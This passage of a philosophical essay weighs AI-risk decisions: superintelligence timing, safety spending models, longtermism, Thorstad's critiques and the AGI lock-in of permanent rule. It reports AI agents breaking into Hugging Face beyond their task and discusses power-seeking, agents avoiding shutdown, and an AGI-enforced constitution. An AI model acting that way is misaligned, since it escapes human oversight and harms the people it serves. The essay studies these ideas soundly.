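Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper does not mention consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, and proposes as a minimum the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that one can study the trade-offs to inform a decision without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the risks of surgery before the patient chooses.

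But a heart patient who chooses risky surgery decides only for herself, while launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once, including healthy 20-year-olds who would do better to wait and people who would refuse at any age. A majority vote would not fully solve this problem, since the young might outvote patients who will die without a cure, or the old and sick might impose a risk on children who cannot vote. Häggström feared that Amodei, who was still pressing ahead early in the year, would read the paper as encouragement to go faster. By September Amodei was arguing for a slower pace, though he did not propose putting the decision to the world's population.

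## How much should be spent on AI safety if only the living count?

Waiting for safer AI saves fewer of the people now alive than an equal cut in risk without delay, because some die during the wait. In the delay example, a year's wait cuts the risk by one percentage point and adds 26 million expected survivors among people now alive. If spending could achieve the same cut without the wait, it would add 82 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asked how much a society should pay for this kind of risk reduction. Like Bostrom, he began with people who care only about their own lives.

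### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

At $10 million per statistical life, the usual American figure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, which is about $85,000 per American. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. These figures assume that the spending removes the whole risk, and removing only part of it is worth less.

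Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which lowered GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects everyone else.

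### The model and its simulations

In Jones's model, spending can remove only part of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before:

remaining risk = p × (1 − f) + p × f × (1 − k)ⁿ

The risk of extinction without safety spending is p, and f is the share of that risk that spending can remove. Spending one year's GDP would remove a fraction k of that share, and n is the number of years' worth of GDP that people spend. His central values are 1% for p and one half for both f and k, so spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. People face the risk once, after ten years, and until then they spend a fixed share of their income on safety each year.

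With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part of the risk.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He drew values between 0 and 2% for the risk, 0 and 1 for f, 0 and 0.99 for k, $5 million and $15 million for the value of a life, and 5 and 20 years for the time until the danger. He repeated the simulations with one future generation as large as today's population, and again with risks of up to 10%.

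| | Only the living count | One future generation also counts | Only the living count, risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of GDP a year | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which the best spending is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Simulations in which it is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

His main finding is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future people count for nothing. The best amount is zero when the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

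These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rough calculation. Giving up 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mismatch units, because it compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the loss of only one year's consumption.

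For people who care only about their own lives, counting all ten years reduces the best amount of spending to zero at the central values, and it is also zero in most of the simulations in the first column. Spending becomes worthwhile for them once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a 5% risk the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Under these assumptions, counting one future generation would raise the best amount at a 1% risk from zero to about 5% of GDP a year.

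There is still a case for spending, however. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He also makes a pessimistic assumption about small budgets. His central value for k implies that the first $310 billion, about 1% of American GDP, would lower the risk of extinction by only about one in 29,000. If the first few billion dollars achieve much more than that, they are worth spending even at a 1% risk.

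### What people spend now

Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety spending. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017, and spending has grown a great deal since. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the grant-maker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, while Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in a year. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Companies also pay for their own safety research, but its cost is hard to separate from the rest of their work. In total, American spending might be one or two billion dollars a year, less than 0.01% of GDP.

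In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is over $310 billion a year, which is more than the $285.9 billion that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for all private investment in AI in the United States in 2025. A tenth of Jones's 1% would still be at least fifteen times current spending on AI safety.

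### Using the government's own method

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reaches a similar conclusion with the cost-benefit methods American agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the risk stays constant, these estimates together imply about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

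They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
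2. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes the test even if nobody else counts. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

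The argument is strongest for pandemics, because we have some idea from history of how often they happen. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that, so the measures would be worth funding even if no worse disease ever appeared.

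AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, or $1 billion a year. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, they estimated that less than $100 million a year was spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Spending may have since reached the level they proposed, although much of it does not come from the government. Whether AI safety is still underfunded depends on what the next billion dollars would achieve. On their most cautious figures, another $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

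### Why not a longtermist policy?

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out of the main argument. Many strong longtermists believe it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. On that view, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it. Voters might also distrust longtermists who asked for modest measures in public while hoping for more later, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics.

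They think this compromise would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would. Many of the measures that best protect humanity's future also save lives soon, so they would pass an ordinary test. Once a government has adopted those, further measures achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance lower the overall risk to 0.5%. Early detection that halves the second chance would also remove half a percentage point on its own, but after the laboratory reforms it removes only a quarter of a point.

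Their proposal still allows for concern about the future by including what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. Refuges in which a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would do little for most taxpayers. But if each American were willing to pay $5 a year for them, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. The Justice Department set a precedent when, in analyzing a rule on disabled access, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible.

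Longtermists could try to increase this willingness through persuasion. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were asked to imagine a much better future. But a budget based on this willingness still depends on the concern of people now alive. If they lost interest in refuges, the budget would fall to zero, even though future people would need refuges just as much.

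### Risks, values and returns

Neither argument has a reliable estimate of the danger from AI. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were reworded. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari lists overconfidence as another possible source of error and quotes critics who think the survey's questions reflect its organisers' worries. Uncertainty could also be a reason to spend more. Lashkari mentions ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, which might lead a government to plan for the worst plausible estimate.

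The value of a life is better documented, but economists usually measure it from changes in risk of around one in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by about one in 1,800 and costs about $120 per person a year, so they need to extrapolate only a little. Avoiding a 1% risk is a change a hundred times larger than those economists usually study, and most people could not pay $100,000 for it out of a year's income. The rough calculation leaves this out, although Jones's full model includes it.

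People may also be unwilling to pay as much to prevent extinction as they pay to avoid separate deaths. Chevalier tests this with asteroids. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them, which she guesses has halved the risk. Over ten years, that is about $0.75 million per American life saved in expectation, a tenth of the value that Jones's model would suggest. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave other countries to pay. Another possibility is that further protection would cost much more per life saved, in which case Americans could value a life at $7.5 million and still have good reason to stop at $3 billion.

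The same uncertainty about returns is the weakest point in the case for AI safety spending. Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar reduces risk more than twenty times as much as Jones's central values imply, though their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. Neither figure comes from measurement. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) observed that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse. If some of them are right, a larger budget could increase the danger. A government could start with a few billion dollars and expand the work that succeeds, but it would need a way to identify that work before a catastrophe happened.

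### What the living would not pay for

Some projects that are too expensive for one country can still be justified by their benefits to people now alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States should not fund it alone, because the benefit to Americans is only $646 billion. But 96% of the people it would protect live elsewhere, so a group of countries could reasonably share the cost.

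Future people's interests matter more when safety requires delay. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops, so a decision about safety spending cannot always be separated from one about pace. Suppose a year's delay lowered the risk in the delay example from 10% to only 9.7%. The expected number of survivors among people now alive would fall by about 31 million, so the delay would fail a cost-benefit analysis that counted only their survival. If 100 billion people could live later, the same delay would add 300 million expected lives. A difference of 0.3 percentage points is therefore enough to change the decision for anyone who gives those later lives substantial weight, even if Shulman and Thornley are right that the two policies differ little in how much they reduce existential risk.

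## Does the size of the far future outweigh everything else?

At roughly today's population, the 100 billion later people in the delay example would fill only 1,000 years. Humanity could last far longer and might one day live beyond Earth. Some philosophers conclude that a decision's effects on the distant future matter more than all its effects on people now alive. Their argument grew out of an earlier case for moving quickly.

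### A second's delay and a percentage point of risk

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, the region would hold 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay would then prevent about 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

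Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though hardly any charity could do as much good as settling the galaxies one second sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. A year's delay loses one year of a very long future, but extinction loses all of it. If that future would last a billion years and each year is equally valuable, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

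He addressed this advice to people who want the greatest total of well-being. He wrote that those who care only about particular people must balance safety against speed, because the living may die of old age before the benefits arrive. His 2026 calculations for people now alive develop a point he made in 2003.

### A thousand lives for a hundred dollars

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper they first circulated in 2019, reach a similar conclusion from a much smaller number. They assume a 1% chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years, with ten billion people in each century. Ten million centuries of ten billion people make 10¹⁷ lives, and 1% of that is 10¹⁵, or a quadrillion expected future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion then gives:

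10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 expected lives

In a revised version, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate what such a cut would cost. They suppose that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. That would lower the risk by one in 100,000, or by one in a trillion for each $100 spent. They compare this with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000. The table gives the expected lives saved by $100 under each of their three estimates of how many people will live in the future.

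| $100 spent on | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Mosquito nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Of the long-term projects compared, only AI safety outperforms mosquito nets under every estimate, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard data on how much AI safety work achieves.

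The comparison also applies only to the next dollar spent. Greaves and MacAskill are not sure that their view would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its output on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether an expansive form of longtermism is plausible, but they point out that the usual arguments support only a minimal form.

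### What is best and what people must do

Strong longtermism makes a claim about value and a claim about duty. The value claim is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The duty claim is that far-future effects are also the most important consideration in deciding what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the far future might start about 100 years from now.

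Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, like the official who agrees that waiting is better but thinks she owes the cure to patients who are dying now. Greaves and MacAskill try to get from the first claim to the second by appealing to the size of the stakes. A promise, or a person's freedom to pursue her own projects, can justify doing less than the best when little is at stake. They argue that such considerations become insignificant when the stakes are high enough, and that people ought then to do what is best.

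This is fairly persuasive for the choices they mainly discuss, such as how to give away money or which career to pursue, because the better option seldom wrongs anyone. It is much less persuasive when the better option means harming someone. Suppose that killing one person would lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. By the arithmetic above, this would save 1,000 lives in expectation but almost certainly save nobody, and very few people would think the killing permissible. People who doubt that small claims add up, as Curran does, can reject the claim about duty for a related reason.

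### If every century is dangerous

An expected future population of a quadrillion would require an extraordinarily safe future. To have even a 1% chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about one in two million per century. Yet many people who stress the importance of the far future also believe the present century is very dangerous. Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

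Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model based on Ord's work to show how these beliefs conflict. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding up the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

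At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Suppose people now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, and later risks stay the same:

1. Surviving this century secures its value, v, and a future worth V. Together these come to v/r.
2. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
3. The cut is therefore worth f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

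Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 0.2%. In a more dangerous world, the cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century.

More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 centuries like ours when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk starts at 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth just over half a century like ours. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics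 of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common errors lowers the value of preventing catastrophes well below the leading estimates.

The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, later centuries could be far safer. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how much depends on this, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century and 0.01% in each century afterwards.

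| Length of the dangerous period | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.1 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 3 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 82 centuries |
| This century only | 200 centuries |

The stakes are astronomical only if the risk of extinction soon falls to almost zero. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence that it will. A controllable superintelligence might help stop pandemics and deflect asteroids, but new technology has so far created dangers as well as removing them, and AI may not be the last invention that can kill everyone.

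Reducing the danger can still be worthwhile even if it is permanent. With ten billion people per century and a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI, spending $1 billion would then save 500,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. Saving a life with mosquito nets costs twice as much, so AI safety would be about twice as good a use of money. On their lowest estimate of the future population, it would be 4,000 times as good.

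Longtermists can also reply that they need not be confident that the danger will pass. If there is a 1% chance that the danger ends with this century and a 99% chance that it is permanent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about two centuries. But nearly all of that value comes from a possibility they consider only 1% likely.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Relying on unlikely possibilities in this way can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a large enough gain counts for more than any ordinary benefit, however certain. Suppose a stranger asks for money that would otherwise save 1,000 patients, and promises to use secret powers to create 10³⁰ happy lives. Someone who maximises expected value on the total view should give him the money even if she thinks there is only a one-in-10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. If she thinks the chance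 is lower, he can promise enough extra lives to make up for it.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that ignoring such small probabilities, though natural, has a drawback. If we can save one life for certain, it seems reasonable to cut the probability of success by a tenth in order to double the number of lives saved, and then to make the same trade again. After 200 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a billion. Someone who would rather save one life for certain than take that final gamble must either refuse, at some step, a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit or, as with Norcross's headaches, give up the principle that "better than" is transitive.

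Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off also causes problems when many people act together. If ten million donors each give $100 to AI safety, then on Greaves and MacAskill's figures each lowers the risk by one in a trillion, and together they lower it by one in 100,000. If each donor ignores her own contribution because it is so unlikely to matter, nobody gives and the combined reduction is lost.

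One in 100,000 is not an absurdly small probability to act on. Wearing a seat belt is reasonable, yet on the figures that Shulman and Thornley use, an American's chance of dying in a car accident on any one day is only about one in 3.6 million. A government that spends billions on AI safety can therefore largely avoid the fanaticism objection as far as its own influence is concerned.

The case for longtermism may also rely on small chances that the future will be vast. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 0.01% chance of humanity filling the Milky Way would add at least 10³² expected people, which makes more ordinary futures almost irrelevant to the expected total. They acknowledge that the argument may depend on how they treat very small probabilities, which is partly why they include lower population estimates. The lowest, 10¹⁴, leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

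### Not knowing whether an action helps

Another objection is that people are clueless about the distant effects of what they do. Even a trip to the shops can change who is born for centuries afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out when people compare everyday choices, since there is no reason to expect going to one shop to lead to better descendants than going to another.

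Judging an action's effect on the far future is harder when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. They might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of supporting science. AI safety research is a modern example. The 2021 paper lists teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the places doing it. Five years later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The safety research may still have reduced the danger overall, but anyone who supported it by supporting the company also helped build more powerful systems.

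Greaves and MacAskill answer that it is too pessimistic to think safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also work out what someone would have to believe for mosquito nets to be a better use of money. If only 10¹⁴ people will live in the future, AI has a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, and $1 billion of safety work removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent on safety work saves only 0.001 lives. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable but accept that others may disagree.

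All of these numbers depend on the spending reducing the risk. Suppose a grant has a 51% chance of cutting extinction risk by one in a trillion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. With a quadrillion expected future people, the grant saves 20 lives in expectation. If the chances are reversed, it loses 20 lives in expectation. A donor who can't tell which way round the chances are doesn't know whether to support the project or pay to stop it, and the more future people there are, the more lives a mistake would lose.

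She could pay for research into which projects work, or invest the money until somebody knows more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a government could set up a long-term fund to do this. They calculate that even a 90% chance of later governments misusing the fund within a century amounts to about 2% a year, which investment returns could outweigh. But waiting makes more sense for dangers that develop over centuries than for AI systems that companies may launch within a few years.

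### Caution on behalf of people not yet born

Expected value also leaves no room for extra caution, which may seem wrong when the risks fall on other people. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, examines an argument for caution that draws on the work of the philosopher Lara Buchak. In Buchak's theory, a person evaluating a gamble with two outcomes starts with the worse one and adds part of the possible improvement:

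value = worse outcome + w(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and w(p) is the weight she gives it. If w(p) is p, the result is the expected value. A cautious person might use p², so a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

Buchak thinks that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should assume they are as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave him in moderate pain at worst. We should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Nobody knows how future people feel about risk, so Buchak argues that decisions that mainly affect them call for great caution.

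For a total utilitarian, this cautious weighting can make extinction seem better than survival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity's survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40, but with the cautious weighting it is −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, which is worse than extinction. Richard Pettigrew, who developed an argument of this kind, takes it as a reason to distrust deriving priorities from a theory of population and a theory of decision, a method he associates with longtermists.

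Mogensen replies that if the reason for caution is respect for people's attitudes, caution should apply to each person's prospects and not to the total. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2022) gives the example of Afryea and Beom-seok, who are both cautious in the way just described. Each can have a well-being of 5, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10, so someone who applied caution only to the total would see no risk and toss the coin. But for each of them the toss is worth only a quarter of 11, or 2.75, which is less than 5, so both would object.

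Respecting risk attitudes therefore means working out how good each person's prospects are for that person. Mogensen argues that this is impossible for someone who exists in only some of the outcomes, because she has no level of well-being in the others. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but then the principle would hardly apply to the far future. Or we could set people's well-being at zero in outcomes where they never exist. He finds this incredible, because someone who never exists has no level of well-being, just as they have no height.

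His reply does not rule out caution for other reasons. Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion generally strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. That is plausible if extinction is the worst possible outcome. But if a long, miserable future would be worse, a cautious person has more reason to improve later people's lives than to ensure that later people exist.

Respecting people's attitudes to risk still matters for those alive now, who exist whether or not a launch succeeds. If the people in Bostrom's simplest comparison are as cautious as Afryea, and are certain to live another 40 years without superintelligence, the highest risk of death they could accept for a chance at another 1,400 years falls from 97% to about 83%.

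### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Someone who has followed these disputes may be unsure which moral theory to accept. One proposal is that she treat this uncertainty like any other and maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, she estimates how much better or worse it is according to each theory, multiplies each estimate by the probability that the theory is correct, and adds up the results.

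In the earlier example, a delay that lowers the risk from 10% to only 9.7% loses about 31 million expected survivors among people now alive and adds 300 million expected later lives. If each life counts equally, someone unsure whether the total view or a strict person-affecting view is right should support the delay when she gives the total view more than about a one-in-ten chance of being right. With a quadrillion later people, the delay adds three trillion expected lives, and a chance of about one in 100,000 is enough.

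Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017) that when enough future lives are at stake, people who maximise expected choiceworthiness will act as the total view or a critical-level view recommends, even if they think both are probably wrong. Defenders can compare this to insuring a house against an unlikely fire. Critics can reply that it is fanatical, since someone 99.99% sure that the total view is false would still have to act on it.

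The method also requires a common scale for different theories. The calculation assumed that saving a living person matters equally on both views, but neither view establishes this. A supporter of the person-affecting view might say that saving a living person matters a million times more than a total utilitarian thinks it does, in which case the 31 million would outweigh everything else in the example.

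Bostrom and Ord developed the idea of a moral parliament, which avoids putting theories on a common scale. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. If the total view has a 10% chance of being right, it gets ten delegates out of a hundred, however many future people it counts. Those delegates could not force through the delay, but they could offer to support the majority on hospitals and pensions in return for more AI safety research, which also protects people now alive.

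The total view would therefore have some influence but would not dominate. How much influence it has depends on the voting rules and on which issues come up together, and there is no agreed way to settle either. Delegates who think that nobody may impose a deadly risk without consent might also refuse to bargain over a launch at all.

### When the danger is near and large

The objections to longtermism carry different weight when a decision may change the risk of extinction by a whole percentage point within a few years, as in the delay example. The table shows how much a one-year delay must lower the 10% risk to be worthwhile, depending on how many later people count. The second row assumes a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, which leaves about four expected centuries of ten billion people.

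| People who count | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's wait |
|---|---|
| Only those now alive | 0.69 percentage points |
| 40 billion later people as well | 0.12 percentage points |
| 100 billion later people as well | 0.05 percentage points |
| A quadrillion later people as well | 0.000006 percentage points |

Thorstad's pessimistic model reduces the importance of later people, but cutting the risk by one percentage point is still about eight times what is needed in the second row. The worry about tiny probabilities almost disappears for a government or a leading company that can change the risk this much, though it remains for a donor with $100. Distant effects are also easier to foresee than usual, because the decision affects the far future mainly by determining whether humanity survives the launch.

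It is still hard to know whether a particular policy makes the launch safer. With a quadrillion future people, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in 18 million and a terrible mistake if it raises the risk by that much. Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause that precisely. The more future people there are, the less it matters how many people die during the pause, and the more the decision depends on whether the pause would raise or lower the risk.

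The danger from AI may be smaller than longtermists assume. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the argument that AI systems with many different goals will seek power, because power helps to achieve almost any goal, and will end up permanently disempowering humanity. He accepts that power is often useful, but money is useful to him too, and he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about such things that they would accept a catastrophe for humanity to gain power.

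Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards in certain simple environments, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means not being switched off. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about the goals that training produces. He points out that most ways of reshuffling his own values would have him rob or attack an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but it is not just luck that he helps her. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds.

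An old model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what newer agents with a task and internet access will do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went well beyond their task, but they did not try to take permanent control of humanity, so the incident does not supply the step that Thorstad finds missing. His criticism also does not rule out other dangers, such as people using AI to design a disease.

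Suppose his doubts persuaded someone to put the risk of launching now at 1% instead of 10%, and a year of safety work would still remove a tenth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. If only people now alive count, waiting would be wrong, because it would have to lower the risk by about 0.75 points. Waiting would be right if future people count too and there will be 100 billion of them, because a cut of about 0.06 points would then be enough. But if every later century also carries a 20% risk of extinction, the cut would have to be about 0.13 points, and launching now would be slightly better even on the total view.

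## May one generation settle what later ones cannot undo?

A future could contain enormous total well-being even if nobody in it could ever remove the people in charge. Many people would still think that whoever set it up had wronged those who came later. Theories of intergenerational justice try to explain why without appealing to total well-being.

### What a generation must leave behind

John Rawls gave the best-known answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs, or which generation they belong to. They must agree on how much each generation should save for its successors. In the later version of his argument, they choose the rate of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under this just savings principle, poor generations are required to save less than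 richer ones. Once a society can sustain just institutions, such as fair courts and free elections, it need only preserve them. Rawls thereby avoided the huge rates of saving that worry economists who set pure time preference at zero.

A generation could save far more than Rawls required and still be unjust. In an AI boom, for example, people could leave their grandchildren fifty times richer but let the same technology destroy the courts and elections that the saving was meant to support.

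A sufficiency principle requires each generation to leave later people at least enough, but it is hard to decide what counts as enough. A benevolent dictatorship could provide food, housing and good health for ever, so it could satisfy the principle unless "enough" includes a say in government.

Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that one person dominates another if she can interfere in his choices and he has no control over how she uses that power. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. Earlier generations always have some power over later ones, who cannot vote in the past, so if that alone were domination, no generation could avoid dominating those that follow. A workable version of the view has to consider how much later people can undo. For example, they can repeal a bad tax but may be unable to remove an AI system that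 controls the police.

These theories handle the non-identity problem better than a strict person-affecting view because they do not depend on whether a person would have been better off under another policy. Someone who lacks enough has a complaint even if she would not otherwise have existed. The just savings principle entitles whoever makes up the next generation to a fair inheritance. And a slave owner dominates a child born into slavery even if she exists only because slavery brought her parents together.

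The theories also have gaps. On the sufficiency view, Clare's decision to conceive at once was not wrong if forty good years are enough. None of the three explains why losing later generations to extinction would be bad. People who never exist lack nothing and have no master, and Rawls took it for granted that there would be later generations.

### How AI could make rules permanent

Past rulers could not bind people for ever. They died, their successors had other ideas, and their soldiers could refuse orders. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that artificial general intelligence could remove all these limits. The essay belongs to "Better Futures", a series on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill takes the central mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, a study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose one country,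 company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for example through police and military robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
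4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs doing the work have kept the same goals as they learn.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival powers could bind each other in the same way, through a treaty that both sides' robots enforce.

Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design successors who share their values. A dictator who had designed his subjects to support him would not need to spy on them, because he would know they would never rebel. His subjects might have everything they wanted, so a defender of sufficiency would struggle to say what was wrong. A republican could object that the dictator had chosen their wishes for them.

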